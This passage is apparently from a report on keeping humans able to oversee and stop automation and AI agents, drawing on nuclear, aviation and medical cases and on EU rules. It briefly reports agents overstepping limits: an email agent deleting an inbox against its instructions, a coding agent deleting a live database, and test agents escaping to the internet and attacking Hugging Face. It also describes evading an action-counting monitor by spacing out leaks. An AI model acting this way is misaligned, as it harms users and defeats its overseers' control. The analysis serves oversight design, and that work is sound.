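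A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025), counts against the idea that AI does harm while doctors are still using it. It followed one centre for three years with AI in half of its examination rooms, and detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. The study covered 53 doctors, according to an author commentary (2026), but it was not randomised, and the doctors may have improved with experience, which could have hidden a loss. In Poland, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach et al., 2025) even found better results among doctors who had trained with AI, though it studied only six.

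*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence that doctors perform worse without AI after using it. Considered alongside the Norwegian and Japanese results, that study is a reason to measure how doctors perform without AI, but it is weak evidence for predicting how far their performance will fall.

### Pilots, and rules that require recent practice

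Pilots have used automation for much longer, and evidence from them suggests that some skills last better than others. Gan and Gan cite a 2014 simulator study by Stephen Casner and colleagues, which found that airline pilots who relied on automation could still control the aircraft fairly well by hand. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. A person who takes over from an AI agent will mainly need thinking skills of this kind.

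Recent practice appears to matter more than long experience. In a 2016 study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, recent flying practice was a better predictor than total flight experience of how well they flew a precision approach by hand. The study compared pilots who already differed in how much they flew, so other differences between them could explain the result.

In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA was not in a good position to determine how often pilots did so.

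Some rules require a minimum amount of recent practice. A licensed US reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter to keep an active licence. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. All licensed operators also take an annual operating test and practise responding to specified abnormal events every year, on a simulator where necessary. A US airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days.

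The three landings keep a pilot used to the aircraft, but they can all be routine. The reactor rules also cover events that an operator may never meet at work, which is closer to what an organisation needs to keep people ready for a rare failure. In *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, the European Society for Organ Transplantation recommends periodic "AI-off" practice. An organisation adopting that idea would still have to decide how much practice is enough.

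### How a better checker can leave weaker people

Gan and Gan's model, published in September 2026, describes an organisation whose staff look for a particular kind of error with the help of an automatic checker that sometimes stops working. Bainbridge had argued that good automation deprives its supervisors of practice. The model shows how this can happen even when managers foresee the loss and bear the full cost of every missed error.

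The model begins by measuring how well people can tell flawed work from sound work. Three sources of evidence contribute: simple tests that anyone could do, specialist human skill, and the checker. Each has a number for its strength, and the numbers add up. If staff wrongly reject 5% of sound work, the share of errors they detect is

detection = Φ(√(0.25 + human skill + checker) − 1.645)

where 0.25 is the strength of the simple tests and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. When the checker fails, its number becomes zero.

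Human skill then declines by 15% each period unless practice or training replaces it. Practice is expensive because people work more slowly than the machine. The organisation chooses the amount of practice and training that minimises their cost plus the expected harm from missed errors.

A better checker changes that choice because human skill adds less to detection while the checker is working. With the weakest checker in the model (strength 2.25), raising human skill from 0.48 to 5.12 raises detection from 53% to 87%. With the strongest (strength 16), the same increase raises detection from 99.3% to 99.9%. An organisation with the strongest checker therefore gains little from spending on skill except when the checker fails, so it cuts that spending.

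| Checker | Human skill kept | Detection while it works | Detection when it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the strong checker retrains its staff once the checker fails, and after ten periods it has nearly caught up. Over the long run, it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weak checker, so the strong checker would clearly be the better choice if every error could be repaired. During failures, however, the organisation with the strong checker misses 41.3% of errors, compared with 23.0% for the other, and a better long-run average does not undo an irreversible error from the first period of a failure.

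An organisation can instead set a minimum skill level, for example that staff must always be able to detect half of the errors without the checker. In the model, this doesn't raise costs for an organisation with the weak or medium checker, because its staff already keep enough skill. With the strong checker, it raises costs by about 15%.

### How large a reserve to keep

Retraining takes time, so when the checker fails, an organisation needs more than the minimum skill. In a separate example, Gan and Gan assume that people lose 10% of their skill each period and that new training first helps four periods after the failure begins. The organisation must make four decisions before then, each requiring a skill level of 1.

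If an organisation needs a skill level of 1 and keeps 90% of its skill each period, starting with exactly 1 is enough for the first decision but leaves only 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 for the next three. To have 1 left at the fourth decision, it must start with 1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.372. In general, the starting level must be the required level divided by q^(L−1), where q is the share of skill that survives each period and L is the number of periods before new training helps. If retraining took eight periods instead of four, the organisation would have to start with 2.09.

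The two examples can be combined to estimate how much skill an organisation needs. Detecting half of the errors without a checker takes a skill level of 2.46. If skill falls by 10% per period and retraining takes four periods, the organisation would need about 3.4 at the start, or seven times what the organisation with the strong checker keeps. It would need less if qualified staff were already due to arrive, or if checking by hand during the failure restored some skill.

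Gan and Gan's numbers are all illustrative, not estimates from a real organisation. They assume that human skill adds evidence that the checker lacks, that errors are equally common whether or not the checker works, and that the organisation knows when the checker has failed. They leave out automation bias. If an attacker timed errors to coincide with a failure, a plan based on average losses would fail, though a permanent minimum would still apply to the kinds of error it covers. The main result also depends on skill and the checker being substitutes. This holds in the model if staff mistakenly reject more than about 2.3% of sound work, or if the checker detects at least half of the errors with only the simple tests. Some real tools may instead make an expert's judgement more valuable.

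The reserve calculation needs fewer assumptions than the rest, and an organisation can measure its inputs. Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors in otherwise correct work and recording how many of those errors people find with and without the checker. A test with 100 flawed and 100 sound cases could distinguish staff who detect half of the errors from staff who detect 90%, but it would be too small to show a decline over a single period. Repeated tests would show how fast skill fades, and training records would show how long it takes to rebuild.

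### Whether to keep a skill that machines perform better

Maintaining a skill may seem wasteful when a machine performs the task better. Practising on real cases also harms people. In the 44 trials of AI in colonoscopy that Zhou cites, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. If those figures hold in ordinary practice, doing 100 examinations without AI for practice would leave about eight more patients with undetected adenomas.

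Simulators and planted errors avoid much of that burden, but the objection holds for many skills. Gan and Gan accept that the reserve can be small or zero if a second check remains, if outside experts can arrive in time, or if the organisation can safely postpone the decision. A hospital can postpone most colonoscopies until its AI is working again. Keeping a skill can also give false reassurance. If a task is too fast or too complex for anyone to do well, practice will not make people a safe replacement for the machine.

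Even if a machine performs better on average, people need to be able to do its task themselves when the machine can stop working while a decision cannot wait, and a practised person could still prevent an irreversible failure. The machine's average performance doesn't matter then, because without the person nothing would do the task. For example, if an airliner's autopilot disconnects over the ocean, the pilot needs to be able to fly the plane, even if the autopilot flies more smoothly.

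The skill worth keeping may also be much narrower than the job that was automated. A company whose agents make 10,000 database changes a year needs someone who can restore the database without an agent's help, and who has done so recently enough to finish before customers need it. It doesn't need engineers who could write all the changes by hand, since most changes can wait.

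## Being able to intervene

Intervening means stopping, overriding or replacing an automated action in time to change the outcome. Undoing an action also counts if it happens before the damage becomes irreversible. Each of these takes different preparation, so staff who have a stop button may still be unable to override, replace or undo an action. Likewise, an engineer who can restore a database also needs a way to stop the agent that is damaging it.

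### Four ways to intervene

*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) uses the example of a car that parks itself. The driver can pause the car while small children walk past, take the wheel to keep it off the soil around a tree, or make it change direction further from the tree than it normally would. After each intervention, the car resumes parking itself, whereas an emergency stop would end the process. Herrmann thinks such interventions should be exceptions. If people routinely have to correct a system, its owner should replace or reconfigure it.

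For an agent that changes a company's records, the main forms of intervention are stopping, overriding, taking over and undoing. A person needs five things for each:

| | Authority | Working means | Information | Time | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stopping** | Permission to halt the agent without asking | A control that works even if the agent ignores messages | A sign that something is wrong | Until the next harmful command | Half-finished work that can wait |
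| **Overriding** | The right to replace the agent's decision | A command that the agent cannot reverse | The correct decision in this case | Until the decision takes effect | The result of the new decision |
| **Taking over** | Responsibility for the whole task | Manual controls and recent practice | The present state of the work | Long enough to form a picture of it | A condition that the person can maintain |
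| **Undoing** | Access to everything the agent changed | A tested backup or reverse command | What changed, and what others have done since | Until someone relies on the wrong result | The earlier state, with later work preserved |

Stopping an automated system requires the least knowledge, because the person only has to recognise that something is wrong, but it may also achieve the least. The Ethiopian Airlines crew, for example, stopped MCAS but did not reach a safe state, because the aircraft was already badly out of trim.

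People may also fail to act even when they have all five. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an accident in February 2026 at a railway station near Boston, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. Perez notes that the hazard was clear and that pressing the marked stop button took no expertise or permission. Any rider could have stopped the escalator, but none had the job of doing so. A company that lets any employee stop an agent should therefore also name the person responsible for stopping it on each shift.

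### What a stopped system still needs

An escalator that has stopped is usually safe, although Perez points out that an unnecessary stop can injure riders. A nuclear reactor that has shut down must still be cooled to be safe. Control rods can end the chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive material in the fuel continues to give off heat, at about 6% of full power just after shutdown and about 1% an hour later. For a reactor that produces 2,800 megawatts of heat, 1% is 28 megawatts, enough to boil away about 45 tonnes of water an hour.

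An aircraft's safe state is on the ground, which may be three hours away, so switching off a faulty autopilot in flight helps only if the crew can take over from it. In a reactor, by contrast, operators can stop the automation without taking over, at least for the first few minutes.

Software can resemble either. If an agent moves customer records from one database to another and deletes each original as it goes, stopping it halfway leaves both databases incomplete. The designer can create a safe state by having the agent copy everything first and a separate program check the copy before anyone switches over. People can then stop the agent at any time and keep using the old database. But an agent that continuously adjusts the cooling of a data centre is more like an autopilot, and whoever stops it needs another way to control the cooling.

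### Three Mile Island

The reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shut down as designed on 28 March 1979, but it was badly damaged because the operators then cut back its emergency cooling.

At about 4 a.m., the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened, and the control rods dropped in. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it. A light on the control panel went out because the electrical signal to open the valve had ended. The light did not measure the valve's position, but the operators thought it meant that the valve had closed.

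About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and began adding roughly 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank that helps control the reactor's pressure, and concluded that the system had too much water. Their training had stressed that they must never let this tank fill up, because they would then lose control of the pressure. They turned off one emergency pump and sharply reduced the flow from the other. But the reactor was running short of water. The leak through the open valve at the top of the tank was drawing water into the tank, and steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing more in. No instrument measured the water level over the core, and about half of the core melted.

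The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, concluded that it would have been relatively insignificant if the operators or their supervisors had left the emergency cooling on in the early stages. The operators had authority, working controls and enough time, but their information was wrong and the rule they had learned did not fit this fault. Operators at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant of similar design, had made much the same mistake in 1977, but at low power and without damage. More than a year before Three Mile Island, an engineer at the company that designed both reactors had urged it to send operators clearer instructions, but the company had not done so by the time of the accident.

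Locking the operators out of the controls would have prevented their mistake of cutting back the pumps, which deprived the reactor of water. But it could also have prevented them from closing a second valve in the same pipe, which ended the leak after two hours and 22 minutes and kept water in the reactor. So people can be free to add protection but need stronger evidence before they remove it. After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission told plants of this design to keep the emergency pumps running until instruments showed that the water was well below its boiling point.

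A company can apply the same distinction to AI agents. It could let any engineer pause a deletion, but require a check that nothing still depends on the backups before anyone switches them off.

### Überlingen

At Three Mile Island, operators overrode an automatic system that was working correctly. Before the midair collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, an air traffic controller and an automatic system gave opposite instructions, and one crew followed the controller while the other followed the system.

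On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet. A controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while his colleague rested, and maintenance work had disabled his visual conflict warning. He noticed the conflict 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the collision-avoidance systems on the two aircraft, which coordinate with each other, instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

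The Boeing's crew obeyed the system. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the order to climb, but the crew followed the controller's instruction to descend. The controller did not know what the systems had ordered, and he repeated his instruction. The aircraft collided at about 34,900 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

Either order would probably have worked on its own. If the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. If the Tupolev had climbed while the Boeing descended, they would have moved apart. The human order was reasonable given what the controller knew, and it was fatal only in combination with the automated one.

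The German investigators found that the international rules on using the system were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operations manual described the controller's instructions as one of the most important means of avoiding a collision, while other guidance told pilots not to manoeuvre against the system. In 2003 ICAO made it explicit that pilots must follow the system even when a controller tells them to do the opposite.

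### When the machine's command should take priority

ICAO's choice was sound partly because the system measured the other aircraft's position more often than the controller's radar did and coordinated both aircraft. But the decision to give a machine priority should depend on whether people can tell its wrong commands from its right ones, not merely on how often it is right.

Suppose a machine gives the wrong command in a share w of emergencies. People who are free to overrule it correct a share s of the wrong commands, but they also reject a share f of the right ones. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, the freedom to overrule helps only when:

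w × s > (1 − w) × f

If 1% of the machine's commands are wrong and people catch half of those, they prevent 50 accidents in 10,000 emergencies. If they also reject 2% of the 9,900 correct commands, they cause 198 accidents. Letting people overrule the machine would reduce the total only if they rejected fewer than about 0.5% of the correct commands. If 20% of the commands were wrong and people still caught half of those, overruling would reduce the total as long as they rejected fewer than 12.5% of the correct ones.

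People have to be much better at telling right decisions from wrong ones to improve on a good machine than on a poor one, and they have little time to do this in an emergency. The calculation also shows why pilots needed to be able to overrule MCAS, whose commands could be wrong for the rest of a flight once its only sensor failed.

Automatic ground-collision avoidance is an example of a machine that takes over successfully. The system, which the US Air Force began fitting to its F-16 fighters in 2014, compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up, and then returns control to the pilot. Fighter pilots sometimes lose consciousness in hard turns or become disoriented, so a warning may not be enough. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

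The designers required the system, in order of priority, to do no harm, to stay out of the pilot's way, and to prevent collisions. It therefore waits until an alert pilot would almost certainly have pulled up already. This makes unnecessary activations rare, and when one does happen, it leaves the aircraft climbing with its wings level, which is normally safe. The system takes priority by default so that it can save a pilot who cannot respond, but a conscious pilot can still override it.

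A machine's command should therefore take priority when people cannot respond in time, the machine has reliable evidence of the danger, and its action leads to a safe state even if the alarm is false. Everyone involved must also know beforehand that the machine has priority, which the crews at Überlingen did not.

AI agents rarely meet these conditions when they take an irreversible action, but a simple program can meet them when it blocks one, provided that blocking is safe. For example, a program can reasonably stop both an agent and a hurried engineer from deleting a database until it has verified a recent copy elsewhere.

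### A stop button out of reach

In February 2026, an AI agent began rapidly deleting the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta. The agent, OpenClaw, manages its user's messages, calendar and other tasks. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes her account. She had told the agent to confirm before acting. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it "like I was defusing a bomb". Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she lost hundreds of messages.

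Yue had the authority to stop the agent and could see what it was doing, but she could not stop it from where she was. It deleted more while she walked to the computer. An organisation that tests its stop control only at the computer running the agent would miss this problem.

The instruction to ask first had worked in a trial on a small test inbox. Yue called it a "rookie mistake" to rely on the instruction for the full inbox, which was too large. Ahmed mentions "compaction effects". Compaction happens when an agent's working text grows too long for its model and the software replaces older parts with a summary, which can leave out an instruction. The trial could not have revealed this because the small inbox never made the text long enough.

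A limit that exists only as text in the agent's instructions can disappear in this way, or the agent may disregard it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a similar incident in 2025, in which a coding agent deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes. The company recovered the data from a snapshot. Its remedies were to separate test data from live data automatically, improve its recovery tools and add a planning mode in which the agent cannot act. None of these depends on the agent following an instruction. For e-mail, the equivalent would be a login that lets the agent move messages to a holding folder but not empty it. Yue would then have had days to restore the messages, even though she could not stop the agent from moving them.

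### Pre-authorised limits

Some decisions have to be made faster than a person can make them. Ghanem's examples come from computer security, where a program may have to slow down a burst of login attempts with stolen passwords, or cut off a computer that is sending out confidential data. If a person had to approve each action, approval would come too late, and the organisation would probably soon drop the requirement.

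Ghanem proposes that people decide earlier. An accountable person defines an "action envelope", meaning the kinds of action the machine may take and the bounds on each. Within these limits, the machine acts at once and people review the results afterwards. Any action outside them needs approval first, and if it cannot wait for approval, the machine may not take it. Ghanem allows an action into the envelope only if it can be reversed within a time the organisation can tolerate.

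That last condition suits most business software, but it is too strict as a general rule. A car's airbag inflates within a few hundredths of a second, and nobody can reverse the inflation or any injury it causes. Carmakers still let it deploy without the driver's approval, because waiting would make it useless and the crash would usually do more harm than the airbag. An irreversible action can belong inside the limits if the harm from delay is also irreversible and likely to be worse. But it needs much stronger evidence, including tests of how often it would happen by mistake.

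Suppose a hospital lets a security agent disconnect computers that appear to be leaking patients' records. Its limits might be:

- at most three office computers at a time, and none connected to medical equipment;
- for at most 30 minutes, unless a person extends it;
- with an immediate alert to the engineer on duty.

Whoever sets these limits needs to know what each computer does for the hospital, but doesn't need to understand how the agent detects a leak. A computer that looks like an ordinary office machine may print the labels for blood samples. The list of exceptions also has to stay up to date, because someone may start using a computer for something else.

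The person has to consider the combined effect of the agents' actions as well as each single action. If the limit of three applies to each agent and the hospital runs ten agents, they could disconnect 30 computers at once. If an agent may disconnect the same computer again as soon as the 30 minutes are over, that computer could stay disconnected indefinitely. An attacker who learns the rules could also fake a leak to make the agent disconnect the computers that staff most need.

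If the agent reconnects a computer automatically when the 30 minutes end, the leak may resume, but if it waits for an engineer who is asleep, the ward may be without the computer all night. The person who sets the limit has to decide whether reconnecting or staying disconnected is safer for each kind of machine, and check that an engineer can respond in time.

These requirements are demanding, but they concern the hospital rather than the inside of the model, so one person can often meet them for thousands of decisions. However, the rule against filling the pressuriser at Three Mile Island was also a limit that people had set in advance, and although it was sensible for the faults they had in mind, it was harmful in the one that occurred. Anyone who sets a limit should therefore record the conditions it depends on, so someone else can recognise when they no longer hold.

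Ghanem argues that even with good limits, people must keep the authority to halt the system from outside. If an attacker has corrupted the model, any safety check that runs on the same model may be corrupted too. A separate, simple program may trigger the halt, but a person must still decide when it should do so and answer for that decision.

### Who has the power to stop an agent

When an agent's actions cross company boundaries, the person who sees the problem may have no control over the agent. In July 2026, as Perez recounts, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in an internal security test found a way to communicate and got out onto the internet. Seven hundred of them compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, but it could only block the agents from its own systems, not switch them off. OpenAI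 traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later.

The opposite problem arises when an authority can stop a system only crudely. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July, after training a filter to address the government's concern about a method of evading safeguards by blocking that method.

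Perez tried to measure how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, using about 1,400 reported incidents. Two language models from different laboratories coded the incidents under rules fixed beforehand. The models found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained in the analysis. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional authority for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly the technical ability to stop the system for physical harms and for agents. The 80% probably overstates how rare stops are, because an incident that someone stopped early may never be reported.

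Perez also surveyed 40 laws and other governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system. None fully covers how the parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, and when the system may run again. Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every point where that is possible, along with emergency powers over the infrastructure that agents run on. Regulators and independent evaluators would have a right to the evidence they need to decide whether to stop an agent. Because stops will sometimes fail, Perez wants fallbacks that do not depend on AI.

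The law could also require a delay between an instruction and its irreversible effect. Railway voluntarily waits 48 hours before it removes a deleted volume. Requiring a similar delay from any service that deletes customers' data would protect people even if their agents ignore every instruction, because the service would enforce it. The law would also have to require notice to someone able to cancel, since customers can't stop a deletion they don't know about.

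Such a rule would need exceptions. A bank that must block a fraudulent payment cannot wait two days, and a person who asks a company to erase their data may want it gone at once. A fixed interval would also be too short for some mistakes, such as the loss of records that a firm uses only once a year. The rule would work best for actions that are rarely urgent and whose errors people usually notice quickly.

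### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has the best-known legal requirement that people be able to intervene. As set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, credit, policing and critical infrastructure, as well as safety components of regulated products. The people assigned to oversee such a system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

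- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state".

The list covers stopping, overriding and undoing, and includes the need for a halt to end in a safe state. It doesn't define a safe state, set a time within which a person must be able to reach one, or explicitly mention taking over the task. A provider could fit a stop button that works as designed but acts too slowly to prevent the harm, though a regulator might then argue that the oversight was not effective.

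Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market by then will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

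The delay is partly due to late technical standards. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it concerned quality management. So providers still have no harmonised standard that explains what a stop button must do.

Many agents will fall outside Article 14 even after 2028. A program that tidies one person's inbox is unlikely to count as high-risk, as is a coding agent in an ordinary software firm. Article 14 would probably not have covered the incidents involving Yue and PocketOS.

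### European aviation when no person is present

Aircraft fall under separate European rules, but the 2026 regulation requires rule-makers to take the AI Act's requirements into account when they write those rules for AI safety components. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) sorts AI systems into three main levels according to the human user's role, plus a level 0 for systems that process information in the background and have no link to a decision.

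| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistance | Supplies information or suggests a decision | Decides and acts |
| 2. Cooperation or collaboration | Makes some decisions or takes some actions automatically | Oversees the system and can override it |
| 3. Advanced automation | Carries out operations automatically | Intervenes little in real time, or not at all |

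EASA warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that regulators ask whether the person's expected role is realistic when things go wrong as well as in normal operation. Boeing could not justify the role it expected 737 MAX pilots to play when things went wrong.

Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a 2025 EASA proposal covers levels 1 and 2. In June 2026 EASA (2026) published draft guidance that extends to level 3, including operations in which the user is present only remotely or not at all. EASA took comments on the draft until 12 August. The draft is not binding, but EASA intends it as a basis for later rules.

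*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters, describes two kinds of oversight for level 3. With remote oversight, a person at a distance intervenes when the system alerts them. With delegated oversight, no person is involved during operation, and an independent "operational oversight system" replaces the human overseer. Both are meant to satisfy Article 14.

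Remote oversight that relies on alerts works only for failures the system can detect. Someone who does get an alert has to work out the state of the flight from scratch, as Bainbridge's operators did. They must do this within the intervention window, which may be short if fuel is low or a battery is failing.

Delegated oversight avoids the delay but is hard to reconcile with the wording of Article 14, which requires oversight by "natural persons" while the system is in use. Aviation rules need only take that requirement into account, so EASA may be able to allow delegated oversight. The safety case depends on how independent the second system is, since bad data from a shared sensor could cause both systems to err.

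The second system also needs a safe state it can bring the aircraft to. For a small cargo drone, that might be a landing in one of several fields that people chose before the flight. Someone would have to know that those fields are empty when the drone might need them, that it can reach one from every point on its route, and what it should do if the wind has changed.

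## Irreversible failures with no single decision behind them

Having a person or a second system check an irreversible act just before it happens works only if there is a point where someone could recognise the failure and stop it. Some failures have no such point. A fault can stay hidden until another event makes it matter, steps that are harmless on their own can add up to a serious act, and a careful person can approve an action based on information that was already wrong when they received it.

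### Hidden faults

At Three Mile Island, someone had left two valves closed in the back-up water supply to the steam generators. The operators discovered this eight minutes into the accident. The presidential commission concluded that the delay had no significant effect on the outcome but added to the confusion. The closed valves did no harm while the main pumps were running, so nobody had a reason to intervene. People may not notice a latent failure like this one until they need the protection it has disabled.

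The FAA's 2024 rule on system safety requires aircraft manufacturers to eliminate dangerous hidden faults where practical, and otherwise to shorten the time they can stay hidden. Three more conditions apply when two failures together would be catastrophic and one could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that further protection is impractical. The probabilities of the hidden faults that could combine with any given second failure must add up to no more than one in 1,000. Once a hidden fault is present, the chance of the catastrophe must be no more than about one in 100,000 per flight hour. The FAA calls the last two conditions "limit latency" and "residual risk".

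The usual limit for a catastrophic failure, one in a billion per flight hour, still applies to the combination. If a hidden fault is present with a probability of one in 1,000, the second failure can be no likelier than one in a million per hour, because 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹. Other pairs of numbers give the same product, but the rule doesn't allow all of them:

| Chance that the hidden fault is present | Chance of the second failure per hour | Allowed? |
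|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Yes |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 500 million | No, the hidden fault is too common |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | No, the second failure is too likely |

In the third row, half of all flights would be one failure away from disaster without the crew knowing.

The chance that a hidden fault is present depends largely on how often mechanics check for it. Suppose a back-up valve jams once in 100,000 flight hours and gives no sign of it. If mechanics test it every 100 hours, the chance that it has jammed by the next test is one in 1,000. If the airline extends the interval to 1,000 hours, the chance rises to about one in 100. No pilot can make up for that during a flight, so the choice of interval is the decision people must understand.

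The same calculation applies to a company's backups. If the backup program silently stops working once in 1,000 days on average, and engineers test it every 90 days, the chance that it has stopped by the next test is about 9%. Testing it daily would reduce that chance to 0.1%.

### Small steps that add up

*Agentic Accountability* (Bahidika, 2026) uses the term "tier laundering" for a sequence of actions that each need little oversight but together do something that should need much more. In one example, an agent reads a file of passwords and then sends its contents to an outside address in 25 small requests. A system that checks each action separately may allow all 26 actions, although together they are a serious leak.

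The same thing can happen when nobody intends harm. Suppose a letting agency asks an AI agent to reduce its storage bill, and employees approve each step:

| Step | Why it looks safe |
|---|---|
| The agent reads a folder of 4,000 signed contracts | Nothing changes |
| It copies the folder to a cheaper storage account | The agency can delete the copy |
| It lets an outside bookkeeper view and edit the new folder | The agency can withdraw access, and the originals are safe |
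| It deletes the original folder | A copy exists |

The only copy of the contracts is now in a folder where an outside bookkeeper can delete it. Whoever approved the third step relied on the originals, and whoever approved the fourth relied on the copy. Each was right about their own step, but the agency may lose the contracts for good if the bookkeeper tidies up the folder. Even if the agency withdraws access, the bookkeeper will still know what the contracts say.

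Bahidika proposes a program that counts an agent's recent changes, outside messages and readings of sensitive files. It would require stricter approval if a count passed a threshold or the sequence matched a known pattern. Bahidika did not test the program, and an agent could get past a simple version of it by spacing out its actions. If the threshold were ten outside messages an hour, an agent that sent one every ten minutes would finish all 25 in four hours without triggering it. The proposed counts also cover only one session at a time, so they could miss work spread over several. A fixed budget of actions is harder to get around by waiting because it forces a review when it runs out, but the reviewer then has to work out the combined effect of the actions.

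A rule about the result can be simpler than one about the sequence of steps. The letting agency could require that one copy of every contract always remain in an account that neither the agent nor an outsider can change. A program that checked this before each deletion would block the fourth step without having to recognise the first three. Confidentiality would need its own rule, because the leak happens at the third step. Someone at the agency still has to decide which results are unacceptable.

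### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

People's standards can also shift in small steps. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because hot gas leaked past the two rubber rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets. The sociologist Diane Vaughan traced the history of these seals in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996).

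The space shuttle's designers had not expected hot gas to reach the rubber rings that sealed the joints in its booster rockets. After the second flight, in 1981, engineers found the first of a joint's two rings partly eroded. Their tests showed that a ring with more damage would still seal, and they judged the risk acceptable. Later flights caused more erosion, then soot got past a first ring, and in April 1985 a first ring failed to seal. Each time, the engineers analysed the damage, found reasons to continue and recorded their decision, and each successful flight made the next deviation easier to accept.

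In what Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance, a group gradually comes to treat as normal what it would once have taken as a sign of danger. She argued that the people involved mostly followed NASA's rules, so an inspector looking for broken rules might have found little wrong.

The earlier successes were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. *Challenger* was on the programme's 25th flight, and 24 flights without a disaster rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 12%. The same reasoning applies to a company that gives an agent wider permissions after every month without an incident.

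*Challenger* did have a last checkpoint. On the evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters recommended waiting for warmer weather, because cold made the O-ring seals less flexible. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and the company's own managers reversed it. During the discussion, the engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe. The discussion of temperature also focused on flights with damaged seals, which showed no clear pattern. When the official inquiry later included the flights without damage, it found that seals had been damaged on all four launches below 65°F (18°C), but on only three of the 20 warmer ones.

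Gradual drift only partly explains the loss. Managers could have said no that evening, and an engineer, Roger Boisjoly, had warned in a memo six months earlier that people could die if the seals failed. But years of accepting damage had changed what counted as a good reason to stop. A reviewer can resist this by comparing each new exception with the original standard as well as the previous exception.

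### An error made before the approval

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, though other counts are higher. The attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes Maven as a program that combines data, identifies priority targets and helps choose weapons. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

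The building had once belonged to an Iranian naval base. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a wall had separated it from the base since 2015, and it had its own entrances by early 2016. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an analyst noted the changes in 2019, but in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. The military reviewed the building several times, yet nobody corrected its entry.

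The first recorded sign of the error therefore came more than six years before the strike. That left years to intervene, but the warning never reached the people who could have acted on it.

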